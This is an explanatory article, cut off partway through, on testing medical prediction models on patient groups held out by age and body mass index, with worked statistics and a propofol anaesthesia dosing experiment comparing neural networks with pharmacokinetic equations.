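# Testing learned models on held-out age and body mass index groups

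## What does it mean to hold out a group of people from training?

Holding out a group means testing a learned model on a kind of person that its training data did not include. Researchers pick a measured property such as age, set a limit, and train the model only on people within that limit. They then measure its errors on people beyond it. This is useful in medicine because doctors will eventually apply a model to patients unlike those it was trained on, and because almost every patient record includes age, height and weight.

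A learned model is a mathematical function whose numerical settings, called parameters, come from examples rather than a programmer. For example, a model might take a patient's age, sex, height and weight as inputs and predict the dose of an anaesthetic as its outcome. To train it, researchers collect data on patients for whom they know a suitable dose, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the predictions are close to the known doses. In *Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes*, Meir, Linial and colleagues (2026) built models of roughly this kind for propofol, the most widely used intravenous anaesthetic. They took the age, sex, height, weight and earlier opioid treatment of 12,155 real hospital patients and simulated how each would respond to the drug. Their neural networks predict the drug's concentration over time, and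 the dose follows from that, but the simpler example above is enough to define the terms.

### Training data, test data and the random split

A model's error on the people it was trained on is a poor guide to its error on anyone else. Training fits the parameters partly to chance patterns in those people's data, which is called overfitting, and these patterns have more influence when there are fewer people. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, demonstrated this with the records of 20,207 patients from a trauma trial. They fitted models to predict death within 28 days from four real predictors, including age and blood pressure, and ten columns of random noise. They scored the models with the c statistic, which is 0.5 for a model that does no better than chance and 1 for a model that ranks every patient who died above every patient who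 survived. A model fitted to all the records scored 0.815, while models fitted to small samples and tested on those same samples scored from 0.7 to just under 1.

Researchers therefore keep some people back as test data. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline for medical prediction models, rules out any overlap of participants between the training and test sets. Researchers often choose the test people by a random split. Meir and colleagues, for instance, set aside a random 25% of their patients. The training population is the population that the training data come from, and test people chosen from it purely at random form an in-distribution group.

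A random split assigns people to the two sets by chance, so it can show whether the fitted relation carries over to other people from the same population, and how large the errors are there on average. It cannot show how the model performs on people outside that population. Collins and colleagues object to calling the two sets "independent", because both come from one source. They also advise against random splits in small datasets, where neither set is large enough to fit or test the model well. They prefer methods that use every patient for both fitting and testing, by repeating the two steps many times on different portions of the data. These methods also estimate performance in the population that supplied the data.

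Even within that population, an average can be misleading. Ulichney and Coston (2026) point out in *Beyond the Training Distribution* that a good average on test data can hide failures after deployment if the errors are larger for a range of inputs that is more common in deployment than in the test data. Suppose the dosing model errs by 10% on average for patients up to 60 and by 20% for older ones. Its average error is 11% in a random test set where one patient in ten is over 60, and 16% in a clinic where six in ten are.

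### Covariates and body mass index

A covariate is a measured property of a person. A patient's recorded age is a covariate whether or not the model receives it. Collins and colleagues use the word as a synonym for a model's input, but the wider sense is more useful for held-out groups. A split variable is a covariate whose value determines who is held out of training.

Body mass index (BMI) is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. Our World in Data's *What is obesity and how is it measured?* works through the case of a person who weighs 70 kg and is 1.75 m tall:

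BMI = 70 / (1.75 × 1.75) = 22.9

WHO's *Obesity and overweight* (2025) defines overweight in adults as a BMI of 25 or more and obesity as a BMI of 30 or more, and describes BMI as a surrogate marker of fatness. Meir and colleagues excluded patients from training if their BMI was above 30 or their age above 60. The threshold used to split the data may not match the clinical category it resembles. Here, a patient with a BMI of exactly 30 is obese by the WHO definition but still belongs to the training population.

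### Support, covariate shift and conditional shift

The support of a distribution is, loosely, the range of values that can occur in it. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, define it formally as the set of points around which every neighbourhood, however small, has a probability above zero. If nobody over 60 is in training, the support of age in the training population ends at 60. This is a hard split, whereas in a soft split older people are rarer in training but not absent. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, make the same distinction in their classification of shifts between groups, and regard generalising to an absent group as the harder problem. *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling* (2026) uses the term "out-of-support" only for test inputs in regions where the training density is zero, which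 is where a hard split on an input puts the held-out group.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs X, written P(X), changes, but the relation of the outcome Y to those inputs, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, a second hospital may treat many more people in their seventies, but two patients of the same age, sex, height and weight still need the same dose at either hospital. Under conditional shift, P(Y|X) changes. For example, patients at the second hospital may more often receive an opioid beforehand and so need less anaesthetic. If opioid treatment is not among the model's inputs, the same age, sex, height and weight then correspond to a lower dose. The two shifts often occur together, and Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, consider this the usual case in healthcare.

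Support decides how far a random test set can stand in for another population. If only the inputs have shifted, and every outcome is on record, a formula of Ulichney and Coston reduces to a reweighted average of the errors in the original population:

expected error in the new population = average of [ p_new(x) / p_train(x) × error at x ]

In the clinic above, each older test patient would count six times (60% divided by 10%) and each younger one 0.44 times, which gives the correct 16%. But the method works only if the ratio stays below some fixed limit. After a hard split, p_train(x) is zero for everyone over 60, and reweighting the remaining patients can't make up for the missing ones, so someone has to test the model on older people directly.

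Conditional shift is also hard to measure when the training data excludes a group. Measuring it requires comparing P(Y|X) in training with P(Y|X) in the test group, but a training population without 70-year-olds has no P(Y|X) for them. Chen and Xia prove that the usual measure can then take any value. Researchers who hold out a group from their own data have its outcomes, so they can measure the model's error. However, they cannot determine from that error alone whether the model extrapolated badly or the relation between X and Y really changes at 60.

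### Interpolation and extrapolation

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the ordinary definitions, in which a model interpolates when it predicts between values that occurred in training and extrapolates when it predicts beyond them. With a single input, the distinction is fairly clear. If the oldest person in the training data was 60, predicting a dose for a 45-year-old is interpolation and predicting one for an 80-year-old is extrapolation.

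When a model has several inputs, "between" the training points needs a definition. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define extrapolation as prediction outside the convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of training points. They argue that in a dataset with more than 100 dimensions a new point almost never falls inside the hull, so nearly every prediction would be extrapolation and the term would not distinguish accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that most test points do lie inside the hull when it is computed in a network's last hidden layer, its final internal representation of the input, and that accuracy is more closely related to a point's distance from the training data than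 to whether the point is inside the hull.

The dosing model has only four inputs, but a limit on BMI is enough to make the definitions disagree. Someone who is 1.55 m tall and weighs 95 kg has a BMI of 39.5. Training can include many people of that height, and many people of that weight who are 1.85 m tall and have a BMI of 27.8. Each input is then within its training range, and only the combination is new. A person can even be inside the convex hull of the training data when the split removed everyone with that person's BMI. For example, a BMI limit of 30 allows 67.5 kg at 1.50 m and 108.3 kg at 1.90 m. If two such people have the same age and sex, the midpoint between them is a person who is 1.70 m tall and weighs 87.9 kg, with a BMI of 30.4.

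So predicting for a held-out group may not require much extrapolation. *TabularMath* (2026) is a benchmark in which a known computation generates each table of numbers. Its "OOD" test cases are those with the highest outcomes, yet in one large part of the benchmark, an average of 82.3% of them had every main input within its training range. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran more than 700 tests that held out whole families of materials, such as every compound containing a given chemical element. Most of the tests were easy, and in most of them the test materials lay in regions that the training data covered well. Models performed poorly mainly when the test materials lay outside those regions. In this respect, an age threshold is a harder test than a BMI threshold, because everyone beyond the age threshold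 has at least one input outside the training range.

### Reporting by group, holding out a group, and external validation

Three procedures produce a score for "patients over 60", and the scores mean different things.

Reporting error by group does not change how the model is trained. Researchers split off a test set at random, train on the remaining patients of all ages, and compute the test error separately for those over 60. Collins and colleagues ask for such figures, with confidence intervals, in the TRIPOD+AI checklist. The result describes how well the model serves older patients when its training data included older patients, so it does not measure extrapolation. A gap between groups does not by itself mean the model is faulty. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even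 the best possible predictor generally scores differently in different groups, because the groups differ in their inputs and outcomes.

Holding out a group means training the model without any of its members. If the group is patients over 60, the model's error on them shows how well the relation it learned from younger patients extends to older ones. Some well-known image recognition benchmarks use the same design. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) trained models to recognise broad classes of objects and tested them on subclasses absent from training, as if a model had to recognise Dalmatians as dogs after training on poodles and terriers. Accuracy fell by more than 30% in most cases. The training and test images came from one existing dataset, so that differences in how people had collected them would not add to the drop.

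External validation tests a finished model on data from another source, typically another hospital, where much more than the mix of ages can differ. Butler and colleagues give the example of a model trained on BMI that clinic staff measured and later used with BMI that patients report themselves. They also describe an imaginary sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because the monitoring equipment is different. If the dosing model does worse at another hospital with older patients, age is one of several possible causes. But external validation comes closer to the conditions of actual use than a hold-out within one hospital's records can.

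The procedures overlap when the data are split by place. Collins and colleagues describe a model of deterioration in covid-19 patients whose developers had data on 74,944 people from nine regions of the UK. The developers left out each region in turn, trained on the other eight and tested on the ninth. The c statistic stayed between 0.75 and 0.77. This is good evidence that performance is stable across regions, but little evidence of how the model would perform without training on an age group that was present in every region.

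### Inside for one model, outside for another

A test group is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a particular model if it comes from a different distribution than that model's training data. In the propofol experiment, Meir and colleagues compare their neural networks with an older set of equations that Schnider and colleagues estimated in 1998 from 24 healthy adults aged 26 to 81. A 70-year-old is above the age limit for the networks but well within the age range of the equations. Meir and colleagues therefore state that their labels for the test groups, one in-distribution and two OOD, apply only to the networks.

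*Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets* shows the same reversal with separately collected data. Models trained on either of two datasets that contained only children did much worse on two datasets that included adults, with a c statistic as low as 0.547. Models trained on the mixed-age datasets scored above 0.75 on the children, whose ages the training data covered. However, a model trained on patients over 16 also predicted well for the children, so a model does not always make large errors on people outside its training population. The datasets also differed in more than age, so the poor scores cannot be attributed to age alone.

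### Split variables that the model does not receive

Age is an input of the dosing model, so a 70-year-old patient has an input value that never occurred in training. BMI is not an input, but height and weight determine it, so an unusual BMI can still be detected from the two together. This is not possible if the model receives only age, sex and weight. A person who weighs 90 kg may be 1.85 m tall with a BMI of 26.3 or 1.60 m tall with a BMI of 35.2. If two such people have the same age and sex, their inputs are identical, and no check on the inputs could tell the held-out patient from the ordinary one.

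Whether it matters that a model receives the group variable depends on the outcome. Pfohl and colleagues distinguish models that receive this variable from models that do not, and show that the best predictor gains nothing from it if the outcome is independent of group given the other inputs. Otherwise, the variable adds information. For example, if two people of the same age, sex and weight need different doses because their heights differ, holding out people with a high BMI changes the relation between dose and weight in the training data. The researchers designed a shift in one covariate, but for a model given only age, sex and weight, it is a conditional shift, because the distribution of doses for the same inputs differs between the training and test data.

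## How are the test groups built when age and body mass index are correlated?

Two limits, such as an age of 60 and a BMI of 30, divide people into four groups: those within both limits, those beyond only the age limit, those beyond only the BMI limit, and those beyond both. A correlation between age and BMI affects the sizes of these groups, and it also means that splitting people by age produces groups with different average BMIs. Either effect can change a test score even if the model's error for any given kind of person stays the same.

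### Sorting people with two thresholds

Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 adults, of whom 30% are over 60 and 35% have a BMI over 30. Assume for now that these two traits are independent.

1. Choose both thresholds before looking at any test results, and decide on which side a value exactly at the threshold falls.
2. Find the 4,550 people inside both limits and set aside a random share of them, say 20%. These 910 people are the in-distribution group.
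3. Train the model on the remaining 3,640.
4. Sort everyone else. There are 1,950 people over 60 with a BMI of 30 or less, and 2,450 people aged 60 or under with a BMI over 30. These are the two singly shifted groups. The 1,050 people beyond both limits are the doubly shifted group.
5. Compute the model's error separately in each of the four test groups.

The test people must not influence the model indirectly either. To prevent this when building similar splits for engineering data, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, kept all the records of each jet engine on the same side of a random split. They also used only the training data to calculate the averages for scaling the inputs and to choose each model's settings. A hospital needs the same rules. For example, a patient who turned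 61 between two admissions could otherwise appear in both the training and test data.

Some researchers will also want to know how well the model would do if its training included older people. That requires training a second model on data that includes them, so it makes sense to test both models on a random part of each outer group and use the rest to train the second model.

### Why "or" mixes single and double shifts

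Meir and colleagues define the OOD group in their propofol study as patients who are over 60 *or* have a BMI over 30. As defined, this union group also contains everyone in their "extreme OOD" group, which requires both. In the hospital example, the union group has 5,450 people, and 1,050 of them (19%) meet both conditions.

That 19% depends on the assumption of independence. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on two yes-or-no variables, here "over 60" and "BMI over 30". If a share p of people are over 60 and a share q have a BMI over 30, then

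doubly shifted share = p × q + phi × √( p(1 − p) × q(1 − q) )

With p = 0.30 and q = 0.35, the product pq is 0.105 and the square root of p(1 − p)q(1 − q) is 0.219. A phi of 0.2 therefore raises the doubly shifted share by 4.4 percentage points, and a phi of −0.2 lowers it by the same amount. The number of people over 60 and the number with a BMI over 30 stay fixed.

| Share of all people | phi = −0.2 | phi = 0 | phi = 0.2 |
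|---|---|---|---|
| Inside both limits | 41.1% | 45.5% | 49.9% |
| Over 60 only | 23.9% | 19.5% | 15.1% |
| BMI over 30 only | 28.9% | 24.5% | 20.1% |
| Beyond both (doubly shifted) | 6.1% | 10.5% | 14.9% |
| Beyond at least one (union) | 58.9% | 54.5% | 50.1% |
| Doubly shifted, as a share of the union | 10% | 19% | 30% |

Suppose a model's error is 10% on singly shifted patients and 30% on doubly shifted ones at every hospital. Its average error in the union group is then 12.1% at a hospital where phi is −0.2, 13.9% where phi is zero and 15.9% where phi is 0.2. Someone comparing these averages could easily but wrongly conclude that the model transfers worse to the third hospital.

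Comparing the union group with the doubly shifted group also understates the effect of the second shift. At a phi of 0.2 the doubly shifted error is 20 points above the singly shifted error but only 14.1 points above the union error. A reader who knows s, the doubly shifted share of the union group, can undo the mixing:

singly shifted error = (union error − s × doubly shifted error) / (1 − s)

This works for mean errors but not for medians, and the result still combines the age-only and BMI-only patients. Only separate scores can show that a model performs well on age but badly on BMI.

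### An age split also shifts BMI

Many studies split on a single covariate, such as age. If older people tend to be heavier, a test group of older people will also be heavier, and a worse score in that group could be due to the difference in age or in weight.

The size of this side effect is easy to calculate if age and BMI jointly follow a normal distribution. Let the age threshold lie *a* standard deviations above the mean age. Let f(a) be the height of the standard normal curve at that point and F(a) the share of people below it. By the standard result for a truncated normal distribution, people above the threshold are on average f(a) / (1 − F(a)) standard deviations older than the mean, and people below it are f(a) / F(a) standard deviations younger. Each standard deviation of age goes with ρ standard deviations of BMI, where ρ is the correlation between the two. With σ for the standard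 deviation of BMI, the difference in average BMI between the two sides is

gap = ρ × σ × [ f(a) / (1 − F(a)) + f(a) / F(a) ]

If the mean age is 52 and the standard deviation is 16, an age of 60 is half a standard deviation above the mean. Then f(0.5) is 0.352 and F(0.5) is 0.691, so the two terms in the brackets are 1.14 and 0.51. With a correlation of 0.3 and a BMI standard deviation of 6, the gap is 0.3 × 6 × 1.65, or about 3 BMI units. That is 8.6 kg for someone 1.70 m tall.

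A second threshold on BMI reduces this gap but does not close it. If the mean BMI is 27.7, about 35% of people exceed 30. Removing them from both sides of the age threshold leaves the age-only group, with an average BMI of 25.3 under the same normal model, and the training population, with an average of 23.9. A gap of 1.3 units (before rounding) remains because the older people under the BMI limit tend to be closer to it. So even a group selected to differ only in age can differ from the training population in both covariates.

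The correlation of 0.3 in this example is between the actual measurements. Phi is usually smaller because reducing a measurement to "over" or "not over" discards information. Here phi is about 0.18, close to the right-hand column of the table.

### How obesity varies with age in practice

The formula assumes that average BMI rises with age in a straight line, but in US national figures obesity is most common in middle age. *Prevalence of Overweight, Obesity, and Severe Obesity Among Adults* (Fryar, Afful and Saif, 2026) uses heights and weights measured in a national survey from August 2021 to August 2023. The share of adults with a BMI of 30 or more was 35.5% at ages 20 to 39, 46.4% at 40 to 59 and 38.9% at 60 and over. *Obesity and Severe Obesity Prevalence in Adults* (Emmerich, Fryar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on this survey, noted the same peak.

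In these figures, age and obesity are clearly related, but a split at 60 almost hides the relationship. The obesity rate among people aged 60 and over is very close to the 40.3% rate among all adults. If three in ten adults are that old, phi is about −0.02, and the doubly shifted group is almost exactly as large as independence would predict. This happens because the training group combines an age band with a lower obesity rate and one with a higher rate, and the two nearly cancel out. With a split at 40, phi is positive because people under 40 have the lowest obesity rate.

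The relation also changes over time. In the 2009–2010 round of the same survey, the figures for the three age bands were 32.6%, 36.6% and 39.7%, with the highest rate among people aged 60 and over. The difference between the two older bands is small enough to be sampling error, but a hospital that builds its groups from old records still can't assume that current patients will fall into them in the same proportions.

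The peak comes later in England. According to the Health Survey for England's *Adults' overweight and obesity*, obesity in 2024 rose from 18% at ages 16 to 24 to between 35% and 36% at ages 55 to 74. Mean BMI was lowest in the youngest band, at 25.0, and highest at ages 55 to 64, at 28.7. These means differ by 3.7 units, so a gap of 3 units between everyone over 60 and everyone else is a rather strong example for a general population. Hospital patients may differ from the general population, so it is safest to count the four groups in the data being used and publish each group's size, average age and average BMI.

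### Matching on the second covariate

Researchers can use matching, which means choosing people for two test groups so that the groups don't differ in a covariate the comparison is not about. Schumann, Gaser and colleagues (2023), in *Using machine learning to estimate the calendar age*, used matching to test whether models trained on people without obesity would misestimate the ages of people with obesity. Their models estimated a healthy volunteer's age from 29 measures of heart and blood pressure regulation, plus sex and the recording device.

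The 72 volunteers with obesity (a BMI over 30) were much older on average than the other 884, at 42.9 years compared with 31.3. Two-thirds of the 884 were under 30. Age also affected accuracy, since the best model tended to underestimate the age of people over 70. Comparing the 72 with a random sample of the others would therefore have mixed the effect of obesity with the effect of age.

Schumann and colleagues therefore divided everyone into ten-year age bands and calculated the share of the 72 people with obesity in each band. They then drew people without obesity at random from each band in the same proportions. This produced a training set of 197 people with an average age of 41.4 and a control group of 72 with an average age of 42.1. Both resembled the obese group in age, but the matching left 615 of the 884 volunteers unused.

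All four types of model that Schumann and colleagues tried gave higher age estimates, relative to true age, for the obese group than for the controls. The difference was 5.4 years for one type (p = 0.04) and 5.7 years for another (p = 0.02), and it was not statistically significant for the other two. The tests were one-sided and the groups were small, so the evidence is modest. Schumann and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign of faster cardiovascular ageing in people with obesity, rather than as a fault in the models. Matching can't show which interpretation is right, but it makes a difference in age between the groups an unlikely explanation. Matching was especially useful here because age was also the outcome. A model that pulls its estimates towards the average age of its training set does so about equally in two groups of the same age.

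The same procedure would remove the 1.3-unit BMI gap between the age-only group and the in-distribution group, whose members are inside both limits. Researchers would divide the in-distribution group into narrow BMI bands and draw from each band in the proportions found in the age-only group. This is impossible for the doubly shifted group, because all its members have a BMI over 30 and nobody in the in-distribution group does. The doubly shifted group can be matched on BMI only with younger people whose BMI is also over 30.

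Matching also equalises only the measured covariate, so two groups with equal BMI and different ages may still differ in how much fat they carry and where. Fryar and colleagues point out that body fat at a given BMI can vary with age. The English figures are consistent with this: mean BMI peaks at ages 55 to 64, but the average waist-to-height ratio is highest at 65 and over, at 0.59, compared with 0.51 at ages 16 to 34.

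### Hard and soft splits

Like all the splits so far, the BMI split in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) is hard. It is used in one of the benchmark's 15 prediction tasks, which is to predict whether a person aged 50 or over has been diagnosed with hypertension. Models train on underweight and normal-weight people and are tested on overweight and obese people. A well-tuned decision-tree model was 4.36 percentage points less accurate on the heavier group than on new people from the lighter group.

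The task limits age to 50 and over, but splitting on BMI alone does not equalise age between the test groups within that range. Gardner and colleagues also included a task in the benchmark only if strong models showed a statistically significant gap on it, so their result can't be used to estimate how often a BMI split reduces accuracy.

To build a soft split, in which high values are only rarer in training, Lawal and colleagues assign each case to training at random, with a probability that falls along a logistic curve:

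probability of training = 1 / (1 + e^(k × z))

Here z is the split variable in standard deviations from its mean, and k controls how severe the split is. Lawal and colleagues set k to 1.5. At the hospital with a mean age of 52 and a standard deviation of 16, a 36-year-old has an 82% chance of entering the training set, a 52-year-old 50%, a 68-year-old 18% and an 84-year-old 5%. Patients not selected for training go into the test group. If k were zero, the split would be purely random, and as k grows, the split approaches a hard cutoff at the mean.

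The test group of a soft split therefore contains some young people, and the shift is milder. If age is normally distributed, the average ages of the training and test groups differ by about 17 years under this soft split and by about 26 years under the hard split at 60. The side effect on BMI shrinks in proportion, from 3 units to about 1.9 when the correlation is 0.3.

A soft split also has a theoretical advantage over a hard split, because reweighting can work after it. If selection depends only on one of the model's inputs, the split creates a pure covariate shift. The ratio of test density to training density is proportional to e^(k × z), which stays finite over the observed range.

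The advantage disappears if the model doesn't receive the split variable. Lawal and colleagues split one of their datasets, from an air-quality sensor, by calendar time, which is not an input. Seasons and sensor ageing can change the relation between the sensor's readings and the true pollution level, so even the soft split may contain a conditional shift. The same applies to a soft split on BMI if the dosing model doesn't receive height.

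### Holding out only the combination

In a combination hold-out, both singly shifted groups also go into the training data, and only the people beyond both limits are held out. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) describes the standard example from image recognition, in which a model classifies birds as waterbirds or landbirds. The training photographs show waterbirds on water, landbirds on land and landbirds on water. Waterbirds on land appear only in the test, although the training photographs include both waterbirds and land backgrounds.

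For age and BMI, researchers would train the corresponding model on older people who are not obese and on obese people who are not old, then test it on people who are both. The test group can be the same 1,050 people as in the two-threshold hard split, but the model only has to combine what it learned separately about higher ages and higher BMIs, whereas the hard split requires it to extrapolate to both at once.

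Two side effects complicate a comparison between these designs. The combination hold-out leaves up to 89.5% of the hospital's patients available for training, against 45.5% for the hard split, so a better score could come from the extra data. Removing the doubly shifted patients also changes the correlation between age and BMI in the training data. The two were independent in the full example, but phi among the remaining patients is −0.32. A model could learn from this that old people are rarely obese, which is false in the population.

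Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, make the same point about correlations that come from the split itself. They used images in which a few properties, such as an object's size, colour and position, vary independently and every combination exists. They compared four kinds of split, each with about 30% of the images for training, so the training sets were about the same size. The table translates their splits into age and BMI.

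| Split | People in training | People in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A random share of everyone | The rest |
| Composition | Everyone except those over 60 with a BMI over 30 | Those over 60 with a BMI over 30 |
| Interpolation | For example, ages 20–39 and 50–60 | Ages 40–49 |
| Extrapolation | Those up to 60 with a BMI up to 30 | Everyone beyond at least one limit |

The composition split is a combination hold-out, and the test set of the extrapolation split is a union group. Schott and colleagues evidently saw the difficulty with the union group, because they also analyzed singly shifted test images, in which only one property at a time was outside its training range.

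Researchers can generate as many images of each combination of properties as they need, but with patients they have to use the combinations of age and body mass index that occur, and the group shifted in both is often the smallest. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) also notes that there is no standard method for testing whether models can handle new combinations of familiar properties. A published score for "unseen combinations" therefore means little without a list of the combinations in the training data.

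### When the split variable is the outcome

Every design above assumes that the split variable is not the outcome the model predicts. If it is, the split changes the relation the model is supposed to learn.

*Augmented transfer regression learning for completely missing covariates* (Zhao and Wang, 2026) divides 7,919 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, in two ways and fits a separate linear regression on each side of each split. The regressions predict BMI from a genetic risk score for high BMI, energy intake, sex and, in one of the two analyses, age.

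| Coefficient | Under 65 | 65 and over | BMI 30 or more | BMI under 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic score | 1.202 | 1.016 | 0.755 | 0.446 |
| Energy intake | 0.134 | 0.156 | 0.220 | 0.027 |
| Sex | 1.158 | 0.813 | −0.844 | 1.154 |
| Age | – | – | −0.050 | 0.017 |

The coefficients differ somewhat between the two sides of the split at age 65 but keep their signs. The coefficients for sex and age change sign across the split at a BMI of 30. The coefficient for the genetic score is also smaller in both BMI groups than in either age group.

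Selecting people by the outcome, BMI, can produce all of this without any difference in biology. If two people have the same genetic score, sex, age and energy intake, but one has a BMI of 27 and the other a BMI of 33, only the second is in the obese group. So for any given inputs, a model trained on that group learns an average BMI that is too high for the population. The genetic effect is weaker for a similar reason. Someone with a low genetic score enters the obese group only if other causes have raised their BMI a lot, so within the group, people with low scores don't have much lower BMIs than people with high scores.

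The sign for sex may change because women's BMIs are more spread out than men's. In US figures from Fryar and colleagues, men are more often overweight than women (35.5% against 28.1%), and women more often have a BMI of 40 or more (12.6% against 6.8%). If the British participants are similar, men will have the higher average BMI below 30 and women the higher average above it, and neither average will describe the population as a whole.

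Reweighting can't correct for such a split, because the two groups have no outcome values in common. When Zhao and Wang reweighted the obese participants to resemble the others, the coefficient for sex stayed at −0.84, although the correct value for the others was 1.15. They acknowledge that the BMI split violates the formal conditions of their method and include it only to illustrate extrapolation.

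A prediction model is unlikely to do well when tested this way. If it was trained only on people with a BMI of 30 or more and its predictions stay within that range, it will be wrong by at least 6 units for a person with a BMI of 24, however well it uses its inputs. Schott and colleagues observed this behaviour in models that estimated the properties of the object in each image. Holding out the largest objects also held out the largest outcomes, and the models mostly predicted sizes within the range they were trained on. The "OOD" cases in *TabularMath* raise the same concern because they are the ones with the highest outcomes.

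A split on the outcome is a fair test of whether a model can predict values more extreme than any in its training data. But it gives little evidence of how the model would perform on a new kind of patient, because the outcome isn't known at the time of prediction and so can't be used to tell which patients belong to the held-out group.

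## What did an anaesthesia dosing experiment find with these groups?

Meir and colleagues compared three models for choosing a propofol dose and found that their ranking depended on the patient's age and BMI. A neural network trained on patients aged up to 60 with a BMI up to 30 had the smallest errors on new patients within those limits. A hybrid model, which adds learned corrections to an older set of equations, had the smallest errors in both groups beyond the limits. The neural network had the largest errors for patients over 60 with a BMI over 30.

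One would expect this pattern if a purely learned model extrapolates badly and established pharmacology makes up for part of the loss. But the three models started from different information, and dose scoring differs between the groups. Judging how much these differences matter requires some detail about the equations.

### How the equations describe propofol in the body

A pharmacokinetic model predicts how the concentration of a drug in the body changes over time. The older equations treat the body as three connected compartments. The central one represents the blood and the organs with a rich blood supply, and the other two represent muscle and fat. If A1, A2 and A3 are the amounts of drug in the three compartments and u is the rate of injection, then

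rate of change of A1 = u − (k10 + k12 + k13) × A1 + k21 × A2 + k31 × A3

rate of change of A2 = k12 × A1 − k21 × A2

rate of change of A3 = k13 × A1 − k31 × A3

Each k is a rate per minute. For example, k12 is the rate at which the drug moves from the blood into muscle, and k10 is the rate at which the body removes it. Dividing A1 by V1, the volume of the central compartment, gives the concentration in the blood plasma, Cp.

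Propofol acts in the brain, where its concentration lags behind the concentration in the blood. One more equation describes this "effect-site" concentration, Ce:

rate of change of Ce = ke0 × (Cp − Ce)

Anaesthetists use such equations in infusion pumps. They enter the patient's details and a target concentration, and the pump's software calculates the doses that should reach that concentration. The equations therefore directly affect patient safety. Absalom, Mani and colleagues (2009), in *Pharmacokinetic models for propofol*, warn that young, fit patients may tolerate a concentration that is too high, but the same error can destabilise a frail older patient's circulation.

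### The Schnider and Eleveld models

The Schnider model comes from 24 healthy volunteers, eight aged 18 to 34, eight aged 35 to 65 and eight over 65, according to *Human physiologically based pharmacokinetic model for propofol*. Eleveld and colleagues published a much broader model in 2018. It combines 30 studies with 15,433 measured concentrations, from premature babies to people aged 88, according to Vandemoortele, Hannivoort and colleagues (2022) in *General Purpose Pharmacokinetic-Pharmacodynamic Models for Target-Controlled Infusion of Anaesthetic Drugs*. *Learning pharmacometric covariate model structures with symbolic regression networks* gives the BMI range in the same data.

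| | Schnider | Eleveld |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24 | 1,033 |
| Age | 26 to 81 | 0 to 88 |
| Weight | 44 to 123 kg | 0.68 to 160 kg |
| Highest BMI | no more than 32 | 52.8 |
| Central volume V1 | 4.27 litres for everyone | 6.28 litres at 70 kg, 7.26 litres at 120 kg |
| ke0 at 70 kg | 0.456 per minute | 0.146 per minute |

Both models have three compartments and an effect site, but they differ in their parameter values and in how those values depend on the patient. In the Schnider model, the volume of the muscle compartment falls linearly with age, by 0.391 litres a year, and would reach zero at age 101. The Eleveld model mostly uses power laws and exponential curves, which give more plausible values for people at the extremes of age and weight.

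The difference in ke0 is also large. If the plasma concentration stayed constant, the effect-site concentration would close half of its gap to the plasma concentration in 1.5 minutes under the Schnider model and in 4.7 minutes under the Eleveld model. The Schnider model therefore predicts an earlier and higher peak concentration in the brain after the same injection.

### Why estimated lean mass falls in very heavy people

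The removal rate k10 in the Schnider model depends on weight, height and lean body mass, which is roughly the body's mass without its fat. Few hospitals measure lean mass, so the model estimates it with the James formula. With weight W in kilograms and height H in centimetres,

lean mass of men = 1.1 × W − 128 × (W/H)²

lean mass of women = 1.07 × W − 148 × (W/H)²

At a fixed height, the first term grows in proportion to weight and the second in proportion to weight squared, so the estimate eventually starts to fall as weight increases. For men, it peaks where 1.1 = 256 × W/H², at a BMI of 43.0. For women, it peaks at a BMI of 36.1. Absalom and colleagues give slightly different values, 42 for men and about 37 for women.

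For a woman 1.60 m tall, the formula's estimate of lean mass peaks at 49.5 kg, at a weight of 92.5 kg. The estimate falls to 45.2 kg at a weight of 120 kg and 30.4 kg at 150 kg. This drop is unrealistic, because people don't lose 19 kg of muscle and organs by gaining 57 kg of weight. The formula that Eleveld and colleagues adapted for their own model gives a lean mass of about 49 kg at a weight of 92.5 kg and 60 kg at 150 kg.

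In the Schnider model, a lower lean mass raises k10. For this woman, the weight increase raises k10 from 0.65 to 1.57 per minute, so the model predicts that her body clears propofol more than twice as fast. If lean mass stayed at its maximum, k10 would be 1.27. One pump manufacturer applies this correction, and another makes its pump reject weights beyond the turning point. Meir and colleagues mention the formula's weakness but describe no correction.

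Vandemoortele and colleagues explain that nobody noticed the flaw during development because no volunteer had a BMI above 32. Hold-out tests are meant to catch this kind of problem, since a formula can fit its original data well and still give absurd values beyond them. However, the flaw starts well above the experiment's limit of 30. In the US survey figures, 6.8% of men had a BMI of 40 or more, so for most men in the heavier test groups the estimate still rises with weight. Also, the removal rate matters mainly for keeping a patient asleep, whereas the experiment concerns the first dose.

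### The experiment step by step

The 12,155 patients come from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records, and all of them had received propofol. The experiment uses the Eleveld model to simulate how their bodies respond to the drug. It does not use their real doses or responses.

1. Each patient has a target effect-site concentration, in micrograms per millilitre, that depends only on age: 4 − 0.04 × (age − 18). It is 4 at age 18 and 2.32 at age 60.
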